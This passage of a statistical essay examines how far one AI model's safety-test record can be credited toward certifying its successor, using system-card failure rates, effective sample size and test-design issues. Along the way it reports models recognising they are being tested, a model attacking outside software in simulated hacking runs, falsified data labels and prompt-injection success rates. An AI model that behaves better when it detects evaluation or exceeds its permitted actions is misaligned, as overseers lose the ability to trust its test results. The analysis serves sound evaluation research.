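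Such doubt is reasonable in language-model tests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) considers independence appropriate when each task runs in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, but says it fails for agents and long conversations, where one result can affect the next. Even in fresh sessions, reworded versions of the same prompt are not independent. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by drawing prompts from many unrelated sources and planting known failures to check the scorer.

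### Are the worst-case priors too implausible to use?

The worst case can rest on beliefs that nobody holds, such as that a successor's failure rate must be either 0.1% or exactly 1%, or that a flawless predecessor could only lead to a successor that just misses the limit. Salako, Strigini and Zhao expect readers to object to such beliefs and agree that experience rarely supports them. They reply that an absurd worst case has one of three explanations. The assessor may have left out evidence that would exclude it, and should then state that evidence as a further belief. The absurd prior may be the limit of a series of plausible ones, so that excluding it would change little. Or the assessor may have made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities.

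Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a similar answer. They derive a general solution for the worst prior when the assessor assigns a probability to each of several ranges of failure rates. They treat these probabilities as the assessor's beliefs and the worst prior as only a cautious reading of them. As the ranges become narrower and more numerous, the worst-case answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. An assessor who finds the result too conservative can therefore make it less so, but only by justifying more beliefs.

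Salako and Muhammad's own figures show how harsh worst-case credit can be. An assessor who wants 99% probability that a system will handle its next 46 demands without a failure needs 4,602 clean trials with a flat prior. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the worst case takes 39,000 to 47,000 clean trials, depending on where the ranges begin and end. After one failure, the totals are about 9,200 with the flat prior and 52,000 to 63,000 in the worst case. With only two ranges, a single failure makes the worst-case probability zero, however many other trials succeed. They consider it misguided to call this too conservative, since it follows from how little the assessor has specified.

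This answer is convincing as logic but less convincing as practical advice. Evaluators know things that are hard to express as probabilities, such as that failure rates don't cluster just above whatever limit a regulator chooses. Under the worst prior they do, and if the limit changed to 2%, they would cluster just above 2% instead. Requiring evaluators to put all such knowledge into numbers brings back much of the difficulty the method was meant to avoid.

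A milder approach is to consider a set of reasonable priors instead of every prior that fits a few statements. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for language models and report the resulting range of posteriors. For example, a cautious evaluator who thought the predecessor's 200 clean trials deserved between half and full credit would require 198 clean trials on the successor, the number needed at half credit. That is less strict than most of the worst-case figures, but it still relies on the prior having a smooth Beta shape.

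Littlewood and his co-authors accept that their results may sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety case. They suggest using the results to check more optimistic methods, by calculating how much confidence in the new system one would have to assume for those methods to give the same answer. This also seems to be the best use of the results in AI evaluation, where the evaluator can usually defend more than one or two probabilities but not an entire curve.

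A worst-case analysis also has no fixed effective sample size to subtract from a test budget. ELIR and the other curvature-based definitions need a smooth prior density, which a prior concentrated on a few points doesn't have. The worst prior changes with the number of trials and the claim being made, so its information can't be measured once and carried over to another test. The evaluator can only compare how many failure-free trials the successor needs with and without the old record, and using the record may increase that number.

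## Whether successive models and their tests are comparable

Every method of crediting a predecessor's record depends on how far the successor's failure rate can differ from the predecessor's. In the MAP model, the spread between generations, τ, limits how many trials any archive can be worth. The values of τ used so far were assumptions, but developers now publish enough results to estimate it roughly, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

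### Four Claude models on the same tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic compares the model with three earlier ones on several safety tests. Each test consists of single risky requests, and a grading model classifies each response as harmless or not. Some runs used the bare model through the API, the interface for software developers. Others added the system prompt (standing instructions) from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. Mythos Preview was never released on claude.ai. The percentages below are failure rates (100% minus the harmless rate).

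| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Estimated τ | Most the record can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating, API | 2.93% | 2.86% | 2.93% | 2.01% | 0.16 | 3,300 trials |
| Harmful requests, API | 1.82% | 2.77% | 2.57% | 2.02% | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| Child safety, API | 0.04% | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.30 | 890 |
| Harmful requests, claude.ai | 1.32% | – | 2.22% | 0.83% | 0.50 | 310 |
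| Suicide and self-harm, API | 0.33% | 0.22% | 0.66% | 0.95% | 0.63 | 210 |
| Disordered eating, claude.ai | 1.87% | – | 0.73% | 0.20% | 1.11 | 62 |

For example, the four rates for harmful requests on the API have log-odds of −3.99, −3.56, −3.64 and −3.88, with a variance of 0.041. Sampling error accounts for less than 0.001 of this variance if Anthropic's quoted margins are 95% intervals. Subtracting it and taking the square root gives an estimate of τ = 0.20. The last column applies the ceiling formula for a MAP prior, using the models in each row as the earlier generations. The failure rate is set to 1% throughout, so only τ and the number of models differ between rows.

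These estimates are rough. With four models, the 95% interval for a τ of 0.20 runs from 0.11 to 0.75, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 6,300 trials down to 145. In the child safety row, sampling error accounts for about three quarters of the observed variance, and the true spread could be zero. The models also come from three product families, so the spread includes differences between families as well as between generations.

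The system prompt can affect τ substantially. For the three models tested on harmful requests both ways, τ is 0.18 on the API, without a system prompt, and 0.50 on claude.ai, with one. The higher value reduces the ceiling by a factor of almost eight. The prompt, like the model, can change between releases. Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai prompt before releasing Opus 4.8, to correct behaviour that its reviewers had noticed in testing. An evaluator certifying the product therefore can't take τ from tests of the bare model.

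In the self-harm row, borrowing from the first three models gives a prior for the fourth, Opus 4.8, centred on a failure rate of 0.36%. If τ is treated as known, the prior probability that the model's failure rate is below 1% is about 95%, so Opus 4.8 would have been close to passing the 1% rule untested. Its measured rate was 0.95%, with a margin of 0.26 percentage points. That result alone gives about a 64% probability that the true rate is below 1%. Combining it with the prior raises the probability to 77%, which is still too low to pass.

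### Larger steps, mostly downwards

Many cards compare only two models. The change from one to the other still gives a very rough ceiling on how many trials the earlier model's results are worth, because the squared change in log-odds, d², estimates 2τ², the minimum variance of a prior based on one predecessor. At a failure rate of 1%, the ceiling is about 101/d² trials.

One step in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.1. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

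| Measure | Predecessor | Successor | Change in log-odds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour flags on internal coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% | −0.76 | 173 trials |
| Harmful requests in English (Anthropic) | 2.73% | 1.24% | −0.80 | 156 |
| Prompt injection, up to 15 attempts (Gray Swan, for OpenAI) | 27.0% | 8.5% | −1.38 | 53 |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% | −1.88 | 28 |
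| Indirect prompt injection, internal test (OpenAI) | 3.77% | 0.21% | −2.92 | 12 |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research, for OpenAI) | 36% | 0.17% | −5.80 | 3 |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The successor resisted these attacks so much better that the earlier model's rate is almost useless for predicting the new one. Developers train specifically against such attacks, and OpenAI credits its gains to an automated attacker that it also uses in training.

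Some of OpenAI's tests exaggerate how much models change because, according to its card, the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly. Such tests will usually make the next model look better, even if the two models are equally safe on fresh prompts. The coding comparison avoids most of this problem. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-6 Astra received 34. This is the smallest change in the table, although with so few flags it could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.4 to −1.2.

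Underrating an improved model is at worst expensive, but models also get worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5 and refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests. In long conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model's safeguard results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra improved overall but was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

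The sharpest regression appeared before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening. Early versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests even with the separate filtering system switched off. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested the same way, rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, less than two weeks after SecureBio first received access. An evaluator who had counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as evidence about the early variant would have wrongly expected it to refuse. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the earlier results might have been sound evidence about the complete product but badly misleading about the model alone.

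Hariri and colleagues suggest three sources for a prior: an older version of a model, the full-precision original of a compressed model, and the base of a fine-tuned one. The SecureBio case suggests that sharing most of their weights is not enough to justify assuming a small τ between two models, because its variants shared one underlying checkpoint but differed in their safeguards.

### When the test changes too

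A change in the recorded failure rate can come from the test as well as the model. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the grading model on its harmful-request tests. The old grader tended to give extreme scores, and the new one catches moderate violations that the old one might have scored as harmless. Failure counts from earlier system cards are therefore based on a more lenient definition of failure. The developer can correct for this in single-response tests by rescoring the stored answers. Long conversations have to be run again, because Anthropic also replaced the model that plays the user with a more persuasive one.

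Anthropic reran the earlier models under the new conditions, so the rates in the first table are comparable. OpenAI warns that scores from its previous system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest scores, because policies, graders and datasets change. Published failure counts are therefore a poor basis for a prior unless someone can reproduce the old trials.

Attack methods change because old attacks stop working. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them. It built its fixed set of jailbreaks using attacker models told to break earlier GPT models, and it expects those earlier models to score badly on the set. So a predecessor can have a near-perfect record on a retired test and a poor one on its replacement. Neither record is an estimate of how often the successor will fail against next year's attacks.

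The number of attempts also matters. A model that fails 1% of independent attempts will fail at least once in 15 attempts about 14% of the time. An evaluator can convert between the two figures only if the attempts are independent, and they aren't when an attacker adapts after each refusal.

A small change in a test's wording can affect results more than a new generation of model does. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in OpenAI's card, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. That is a change of 3.5 in log-odds, larger than all but one of the changes between models in the table above.

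Safeguards have a similar effect. OpenAI repeated its office-work test with a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The step between the two models therefore shrinks from 1.88 to 1.03 in log-odds, and the ceiling on what the earlier model's results are worth rises from 28 trials to 94. The heterogeneity thus depends on the test conditions as well as the pair of systems.

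Leaked answers usually distort scores less, but they matter when failure rates are low. In a revision of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. A correction of 0.24 percentage points is trivial for a score near 84%, but it equals about a quarter of a 1% limit on failures.

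An old result on a capability test can become useless within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard setup, an increase of at least 5.4 in log-odds over eight months and several releases. If an evaluator started with a flat prior, counted 200 trials from March with one success at full weight, and then saw 70 successes in 100 new trials, the estimated success rate would be 24%. On a test of a dangerous skill, the evaluator would then miss most of the new model's ability.

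The setup complicates even this comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September, gives 99.9% for the earlier model. Comparing September's 99.9% with November's 70.3% without checking the setups would make the newer model look much worse.

### Models that recognise the test

A developer can keep the prompts, grader and safeguards the same and still measure something different if the new model is better at telling a test from real use. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. By September 2026, Apollo Research had found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.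 In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If recognition rises from 27.7% to 41.1% of trials, the measured failure rate falls by about 19%, even though the failure rate in real use is unchanged. This is a drop of about 0.2 in log-odds, as large as the estimated τ for harmful requests on the API.

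The same assumption weakens the new trials. If the successor recognises half of its 298 clean trials as tests, only 149 of them are evidence about its behaviour in use. With a flat prior, the probability that its real failure rate is 1% or more would still be 22%, and the successor would need 596 clean trials to pass. Trials of an earlier model that rarely noticed tests might then each provide better evidence, but that evidence would be about a model that no longer exists in that form.

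In OpenAI's coding comparison, recognition that appears in the model's written reasoning can't explain the improvement. Such recognition rose from 2.8% of tasks to 9.6%, which could reduce the flags by at most about 7% under the assumption above, but they fell by 53%. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed recognition, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

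Silent recognition is harder to exclude. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish evaluations from real use without mentioning it. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured for GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, given the awareness it found and the short time it had. That caution applies to the sharpest fall in the table, from 36% to 0.17%. An evaluator who can't estimate silent recognition can't correct for it statistically, and the practical alternative is to make test tasks from real ones, as OpenAI did. Even then, a judge model asked to pick the genuine continuation chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

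### Why 2,000 recorded trials can be worth 364

Evaluators often run each prompt several times because a model's answers vary. The repeats are not independent trials, since a prompt that makes the model fail once is likely to make it fail again. UK AISI built its HiBayES framework partly for this kind of nested data, where repetitions are grouped by question and questions by subject area.

Repeated runs of a prompt need the same correction as variants of a reworded problem. For 200 prompts with ten runs each and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 trials are worth about 364 independent ones. Increasing the runs to a hundred per prompt, or 20,000 in all, would raise this only to 396. No number of runs could raise it above 200/0.5, or 400, whereas adding new prompts can increase it without limit.

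The figure of 364 describes the precision of the average failure rate. For a record with no failures, the equivalent number also depends on how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose about 2% of prompts make a model fail half the time and the rest never do, so that its overall failure rate is 1% and ρ is 0.5. Then 2,000 trials without a failure would be about as strong evidence against this failure pattern as 400 independent trials without a failure would be against a 1% failure rate.

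This loss comes before any discount for the change of model. Suppose a single predecessor has this archive, with a 1% failure rate, and τ is 0.5. An analyst who counted 2,000 independent trials would value the archive at about 183 trials on the successor. Counting 364 independent trials instead lowers that value to 130. The same correction applies to the successor's own results.

Prompts that look different can also be near-duplicates in effect. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of similar prompts in well-known benchmarks. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark scored above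 0.6, and a set of hidden-instruction attacks scored 0.88.

They then tested a correction on four sets of attacks and two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, running each set 25 times. Their statistical model gives all prompts in a cluster the same success rate and infers the number of clusters from the data. Compared with treating all prompts as independent or as one group, the correction reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. The usual count of independent samples was too high by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to a 298-prompt test, that test would be worth 53 to 229 independent trials.

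The correction can change which model looks safer. On one set of attacks, the ordinary averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The corrected averages were 26% and 24%, and the order reversed, to 20% and 23%, when the correction used clusters that people had labelled by hand. Part of the change occurs because the corrected average measures something different, giving every cluster equal weight however many prompts it contains. An evaluator who borrows a corrected rate has to weight the successor's results in the same way.

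The corrected intervals also need care. On those attacks, the interval for Mamba narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method found fewer independent samples. The method averages over the clusters in the benchmark and doesn't account for how the result might differ with other clusters. The narrow interval suits questions about those particular kinds of attack, but certification usually concerns a wider population, including attacks nobody has written yet.

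### Running the same prompts on both models

Testing both models on the same prompts is the best way to measure how much a model has changed, because neither model can get a harder set. If the two models' average results have correlation r across different sets of prompts, using a shared set instead of separate ones multiplies the variance of the difference between their rates by 1 − r. At r = 0.8, shared prompts measure the change as precisely as five times as many separate ones.

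The same correlation makes the pooled record less informative. When two models are tested on one set, an attack missing from the first run is also missing from the second. Averaging their results gives a variance of (1+r)/2 times that of a single model's result, compared with one half for separate sets. At r = 0.8, the two runs together are worth about 1.1 sets instead of two. This loss occurs even if the models have exactly the same failure rate, so it is separate from the discount for τ.

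Reusing prompts can also favour the successor. OpenAI sensibly checks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, but a successor that has been hardened against known attacks will do better on them than on new ones. OpenAI therefore had a separate attacker write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, and did not train on that attacker's attacks. An evaluator could similarly split the successor's test, using prompts the predecessor was also tested on to measure the change between models, and new prompts from independent sources as the trials that count towards the 1% rule.

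### What current rules let a developer carry over

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already lets a developer use one model's safety record to reduce its duties for another. Providers can use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter matters only for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk under the Act.

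The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that Appendix 3.5 of the code requires companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Comparable performance on benchmarks is part of that demonstration. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

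The first exemption waives an outside evaluation and the second waives a publication, but as these two sources describe them, neither converts old results into a number of trials or refers to an effective sample size. The company also has to run the new model on benchmarks to show that it is comparable, which can take more trials than certifying it. Suppose both models fail 1% of the time, and the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the successor's failure rate is below 2%. It needs nearly 1,000 independent trials for an 80% chance of succeeding, over three times the 298 clean trials in the 1% rule.

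Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in August 2025, a new model needed no further testing for the policy's catastrophic risks unless it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have a full assessment. A model qualified as notably more capable if it showed a fourfold increase in effective computing power on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In statistical terms, a model that met neither criterion got full credit for the earlier assessment.

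Anthropic voluntarily tested Claude Opus 4.1, although it fell below the threshold. Its failure rate on harmful requests was less than half that of Opus 4. This was not one of the tests the policy waived, but the result shows that two models close in capability can differ considerably in behaviour. If the rate had doubled instead, a rule based on capability would not have detected it.

Anthropic still argues from its earlier models, though less mechanically. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes experience with previous models, along with evidence from the new models themselves, among its reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. The report acknowledges that behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Both limitations apply equally to a borrowed prior.

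## Whether a consistent effective sample size justifies fewer trials

Current rules let a developer skip some duties when a new model resembles an old one, but they don't convert old results into a number of trials. A developer who wants that conversion could argue as follows.

1. The predecessor's results give a prior worth m trials.
2. The ESS is predictively consistent, so each new trial should add one to the total.
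3. Certification takes M trials' worth of evidence.
4. Therefore M − m new trials are enough.

In the running example, the flat prior has an ESS of 2, and with that prior the successor needs 298 clean trials, so M is 300. If the predecessor completed 200 clean trials, m is 202. Subtracting m from M gives 98 trials, which is also what Bayes' rule gives for the 95% pass rule. The argument works here only because the predecessor never failed.

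### Which premise fails

In Premise 1, m has no value until the evaluator chooses a definition of effective sample size and a scale. For the prior from three earlier generations with τ = 0.5, m ranged from 222 to 357 depending on that choice. An evaluator can settle this by choosing ELIR on the log-odds scale, which equals a+b for every Beta prior, and Premise 2 then holds too.

Premise 3 is false because the pass rule requires a certain probability, and no fixed number of trials guarantees reaching it. With a flat prior, the successor passes after 298 trials if it never fails, after 472 if it fails once, and after 627 if it fails twice. A model with a high failure rate never passes, however many trials the evaluator runs.

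The argument also uses "trial" in two senses. An ESS counts every scored run as one trial, whether or not the model failed, but the pass rule requires 298 trials without a failure. Subtracting the ESS from 298 therefore treats the predecessor's failures as successes.

### Two priors worth 202 trials

If the predecessor had no failures in 200 trials, the successor's prior is Beta(1,201). If it had two failures in 200 trials, the prior is Beta(3,199). Both priors have an ESS of 202, but the successor needs 98 clean trials with the first and 427 with the second.

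Both figures come from a link between the Beta and binomial distributions. Draw a+b−1 random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a and b are whole numbers, the a-th smallest of these has a Beta(a,b) distribution. It is 1% or more exactly when at most a−1 of the numbers fall below 1%, and each number does so with probability 0.01. Therefore

P(failure rate ≥ 1%) = P(at most a−1 of a+b−1 numbers fall below 1%),

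and the right-hand side is an ordinary binomial probability. Each clean trial on the successor raises b by one, which adds one more number to the draw.

For Beta(1,201), none of the N = 201 + n numbers may fall below 1%, which has probability 0.99^N. This first drops to 5% or less at N = 299, so n is 98. For Beta(3,199), up to two may do so, and the probability is

0.99^N + N × 0.01 × 0.99^(N−1) + [N(N−1)/2] × 0.01² × 0.99^(N−2).

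This is 5.02% at N = 627 and 4.98% at N = 628, so n is 427.

| Predecessor's failures in 200 trials | Prior | ESS | Clean trials the successor needs | Saving compared with 298 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,201) | 202 | 98 | 200 |
| 1 | Beta(2,200) | 202 | 272 | 26 |
| 2 | Beta(3,199) | 202 | 427 | −129 |
| 3 | Beta(4,198) | 202 | 572 | −274 |

A single failure in the predecessor's record removes most of the saving in trials, and a second makes the test longer than it would be with no record. Each failure adds 145 to 174 trials to the requirement, even though the ESS credits the prior with one more trial for it.

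An evaluator who trusted the subtraction would stop after 98 failure-free trials in every row. With the Beta(3,199) prior, the probability that the successor's failure rate is below 1% would then be only 58%.

The ESS measures how concentrated a prior is, regardless of whether it is concentrated on high or low failure rates. If the predecessor had failed 100 of its 200 trials, the ESS would still be 202, but the successor would need more than 11,000 trials without a failure to pass.

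### An average over the prior's own predictions

The word "consistent" doesn't support the subtraction argument. The criterion can't check the prior against reality, because it averages over results predicted from the prior.

Suppose one evaluator holds Beta(1,201), with a mean failure rate of 0.5%, and another holds Beta(101,101), with a mean of 50%. Both priors satisfy the criterion exactly. They can't both describe the same successor well, and the criterion favours neither. An analyst can verify that a prior satisfies the criterion before the successor exists.

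If the prior is wrong about the successor, the expected total can be wrong too. The three-generation prior has a median failure rate of 1% and an ELIR of 357 trials. Suppose successors come from a population with the same spread on the log-odds scale but a median of 2%. After a long test, the posterior settles near each successor's true rate, and the prior's contribution averages about 180 trials. If the median is instead 0.5%, the contribution averages about 711. The figure of 357 is correct only for the population the prior describes, and relying on it is a safety problem because it overstates the prior's worth when successors are worse than expected.

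Error rates depend on the prior in a similar way. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022), a report on disrupted clinical trials, explains that borrowing raises the type I error rate unless the simulated data follow the prior's assumptions about how similar the old and new results are. A simulation that draws the new systems from the developer's prior will therefore make the developer's plan look safe.

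A prior has to be checked against results that weren't used to build it. An evaluator can do this by building a prior from all the generations except the latest and seeing how well it predicts the latest. In the self-harm test on four Claude models, a prior built from the first three was centred on a failure rate of 0.36%, but the fourth failed 0.95% of the time. Three or four generations allow only a few such comparisons, which makes it easier to detect a bad prior than to confirm a good one.

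### What the criterion does justify

Predictive consistency means only that N new trials are expected to raise the ESS by N, on a stated scale and if the prior correctly describes where successors come from. This makes ELIR suitable for tracking how much information has accumulated.

A defender of ESS could reply that nobody meant it to do more. Neuenschwander and colleagues write that requirements on error rates or precision usually determine sample sizes, and they present the ESS as an aid to designing trials that already have such requirements. Arena and colleagues pair their ESS calculation with Bayes factor design analysis, which simulates studies to find the sample size that will give conclusive evidence for or against each link in a network. They say the two procedures serve complementary goals. On this view, the subtraction argument misuses a planning tool, and the remedy is to use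 the ESS together with a decision rule.

The reply is right about what ESS is for, and it explains why borrowing worked in the secukinumab trial, where the old patients only made the estimate for the placebo group more precise. When failures are rare, though, the total doesn't determine even the precision. Suppose the successor completes 98 clean trials after each of the two priors worth 202. The posteriors, Beta(1,299) and Beta(3,297), both have a total of 300, but their standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.57 percentage points. The difference is much smaller near a 50% failure rate, where a total of 300 gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points at a rate of 40% and 2.9 at 50%. Subtracting an ESS is therefore a reasonable way to plan the precision of a success rate near 50%, but it works poorly for planning a test near a 1% limit.

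### A procedure for giving credit

An evaluator who wants to use the predecessor's results can do without the subtraction:

1. Fix the prior before testing the successor.
2. Report the ESS under several definitions, and name the scale.
3. Calculate the clean trials needed under the actual pass rule, with no failures and with one or two.
4. Calculate the probability of passing over a range of true failure rates.
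5. Set a minimum number of new trials that holds even if the prior is too optimistic.
6. State in advance what will cancel the credit.

Most of these steps follow the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials. The draft also suggests, in some cases, choosing the borrowing method before the company sees the results it will borrow. An AI developer usually knows its old results, but an outside evaluator could choose the discount before seeing them. The draft asks companies to list the sources they left out and explain why, which would stop a developer from submitting only the earlier model with the best results.

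Suppose the evaluator gives half credit to the predecessor's 200 clean trials, so the prior is Beta(1,101). This discount matches τ = 0.5 for an archive of 200 trials at a failure rate of 1%. The prior's ESS is 102 by the a+b count and by ELIR on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, it is 102 by the variance ratio, 1 by ELIR and 0 by the precision ratio. These figures differ so much that anyone who compares them will hesitate to subtract one from a test budget.

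 Under the pass rule, the successor needs 198 trials if it never fails, 372 if it fails once and 527 if it fails twice. If the evaluator accepts only clean runs, the chances of passing are:

| Successor's true failure rate | No credit, 298 trials | Half credit, 198 trials | Minimum of 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 37% | 29% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 14% | 8.1% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 1.8% | 0.64% |

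Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend comparing how often the plan that borrows passes good candidates with how often a plan without borrowing does at the same false pass rate. Here the plan that borrows has a false pass rate of 14%, and the matching plan also requires 198 clean trials, so the two are identical. Half credit has the same effect as keeping the flat prior and lowering the pass threshold from 95% to about 86%.

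They also show why the analyst must do this for the actual archive. In one simulation, they combined 25 new measurements with 20 old ones at half weight, in a test with a nominal error rate of 2.5%. When the old data came from a population with a real effect, the error rate averaged 12.1% across 100 simulated archives but ranged from 0.7% to 41.9%. An average over possible archives would therefore understate the risk from an unusually favourable one.

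The last column of the table assumes, pessimistically, that successors' true failure rates follow Beta(1,49), which has a mean of 2%. The evaluator then needs 250 clean trials to keep bad models to 5% of those that pass. This minimum overrides the 198 trials from the half-credit prior and is 48 fewer than the evaluator would need with no credit. The minimum would be the same with full credit, so the ESS of the developer's prior doesn't affect the length of the test.

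Some changes should cancel the credit for earlier results before testing starts, such as a change in safeguards, or a new grader when nobody can rescore the old answers. During the test, the evaluator could cancel the credit at the first failure and return to the flat prior, under which the successor passes with one failure in 472 trials. The successor could then pass in two ways, with the credit and no failures or under the flat prior with one. Allowing both raises the false pass rate from 8.1% to 10.3% for a successor whose true failure rate is at the limit. If the evaluator has set a 10% ceiling on false passes, the flat-prior route must take 487 trials.

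The FDA asks companies to compare complex designs with simpler ones, and the comparison here is discouraging. The simpler plan uses none of the predecessor's results and passes the successor after 298 trials with no failures or 472 trials with one.

| | Plan with credit (250 or 487 trials) | Plan without credit (298 or 472 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a model that fails 0.1% of the time | 93% | 93% |
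| Passes a model that fails 1% of the time | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| Average trials for a model that fails 0.1% of the time | 289 | 330 |

Both averages assume that the evaluator stops at the second failure. The credit saves about 41 trials on a good model, or about $12,000 at $300 a run, but the evaluator accepts more false passes.

### Savings that need no predecessor

An evaluator can save more than that on bad models by stopping as soon as they can no longer pass. If the plan requires 298 clean trials, testing can end at the first failure. A model that fails 2% of trials then uses about 50 on average, and one that fails 1% uses about 95. The false pass rate stays the same because the remaining trials couldn't have changed the result.

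Adaptive stopping extends this idea to tests that estimate a rate instead of giving a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The tool repeatedly updates a Bayesian model of the results and stops when the 97% credible interval for the average score is narrow enough, or when more trials barely narrow it. It does the same for single questions, so the evaluator can stop repeating a question once the AI model's behaviour on it is clear.

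Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each run completed all of its roughly 2,000 planned trials, while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, or 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores, the kind used in the 1% rule. Scores changed by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

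Those errors are small for a capability benchmark but large compared with a 1% limit, since 0.022 is 2.2 percentage points. These tests aimed for an interval five percentage points wide. With a flat prior, 68 trials without a failure are enough to make the 97% interval that narrow, but they leave only a 50% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop at a given precision from rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis, and considers the second kind well suited to confirmatory tests, which include certification.

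The tool has a safeguard for success rates near zero. When its estimate falls below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. None of the nine settings triggered this, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 of 2,000 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying by ten or fifty instead of five used 1,590 to 1,920 trials and added little accuracy.

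In that simulation, the safeguard switched on below 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, so the default might not have prevented the early stop if the tool applies its threshold to that estimate. An evaluator with a 1% limit should probably raise the threshold. The evaluator should also record a successful attack as 1 and a refusal as 0, because the safeguard protects only against missing rare 1s. The statistical model can't be used for a limit of 0.1%, because it doesn't allow the rate for any question to fall below 0.25%.

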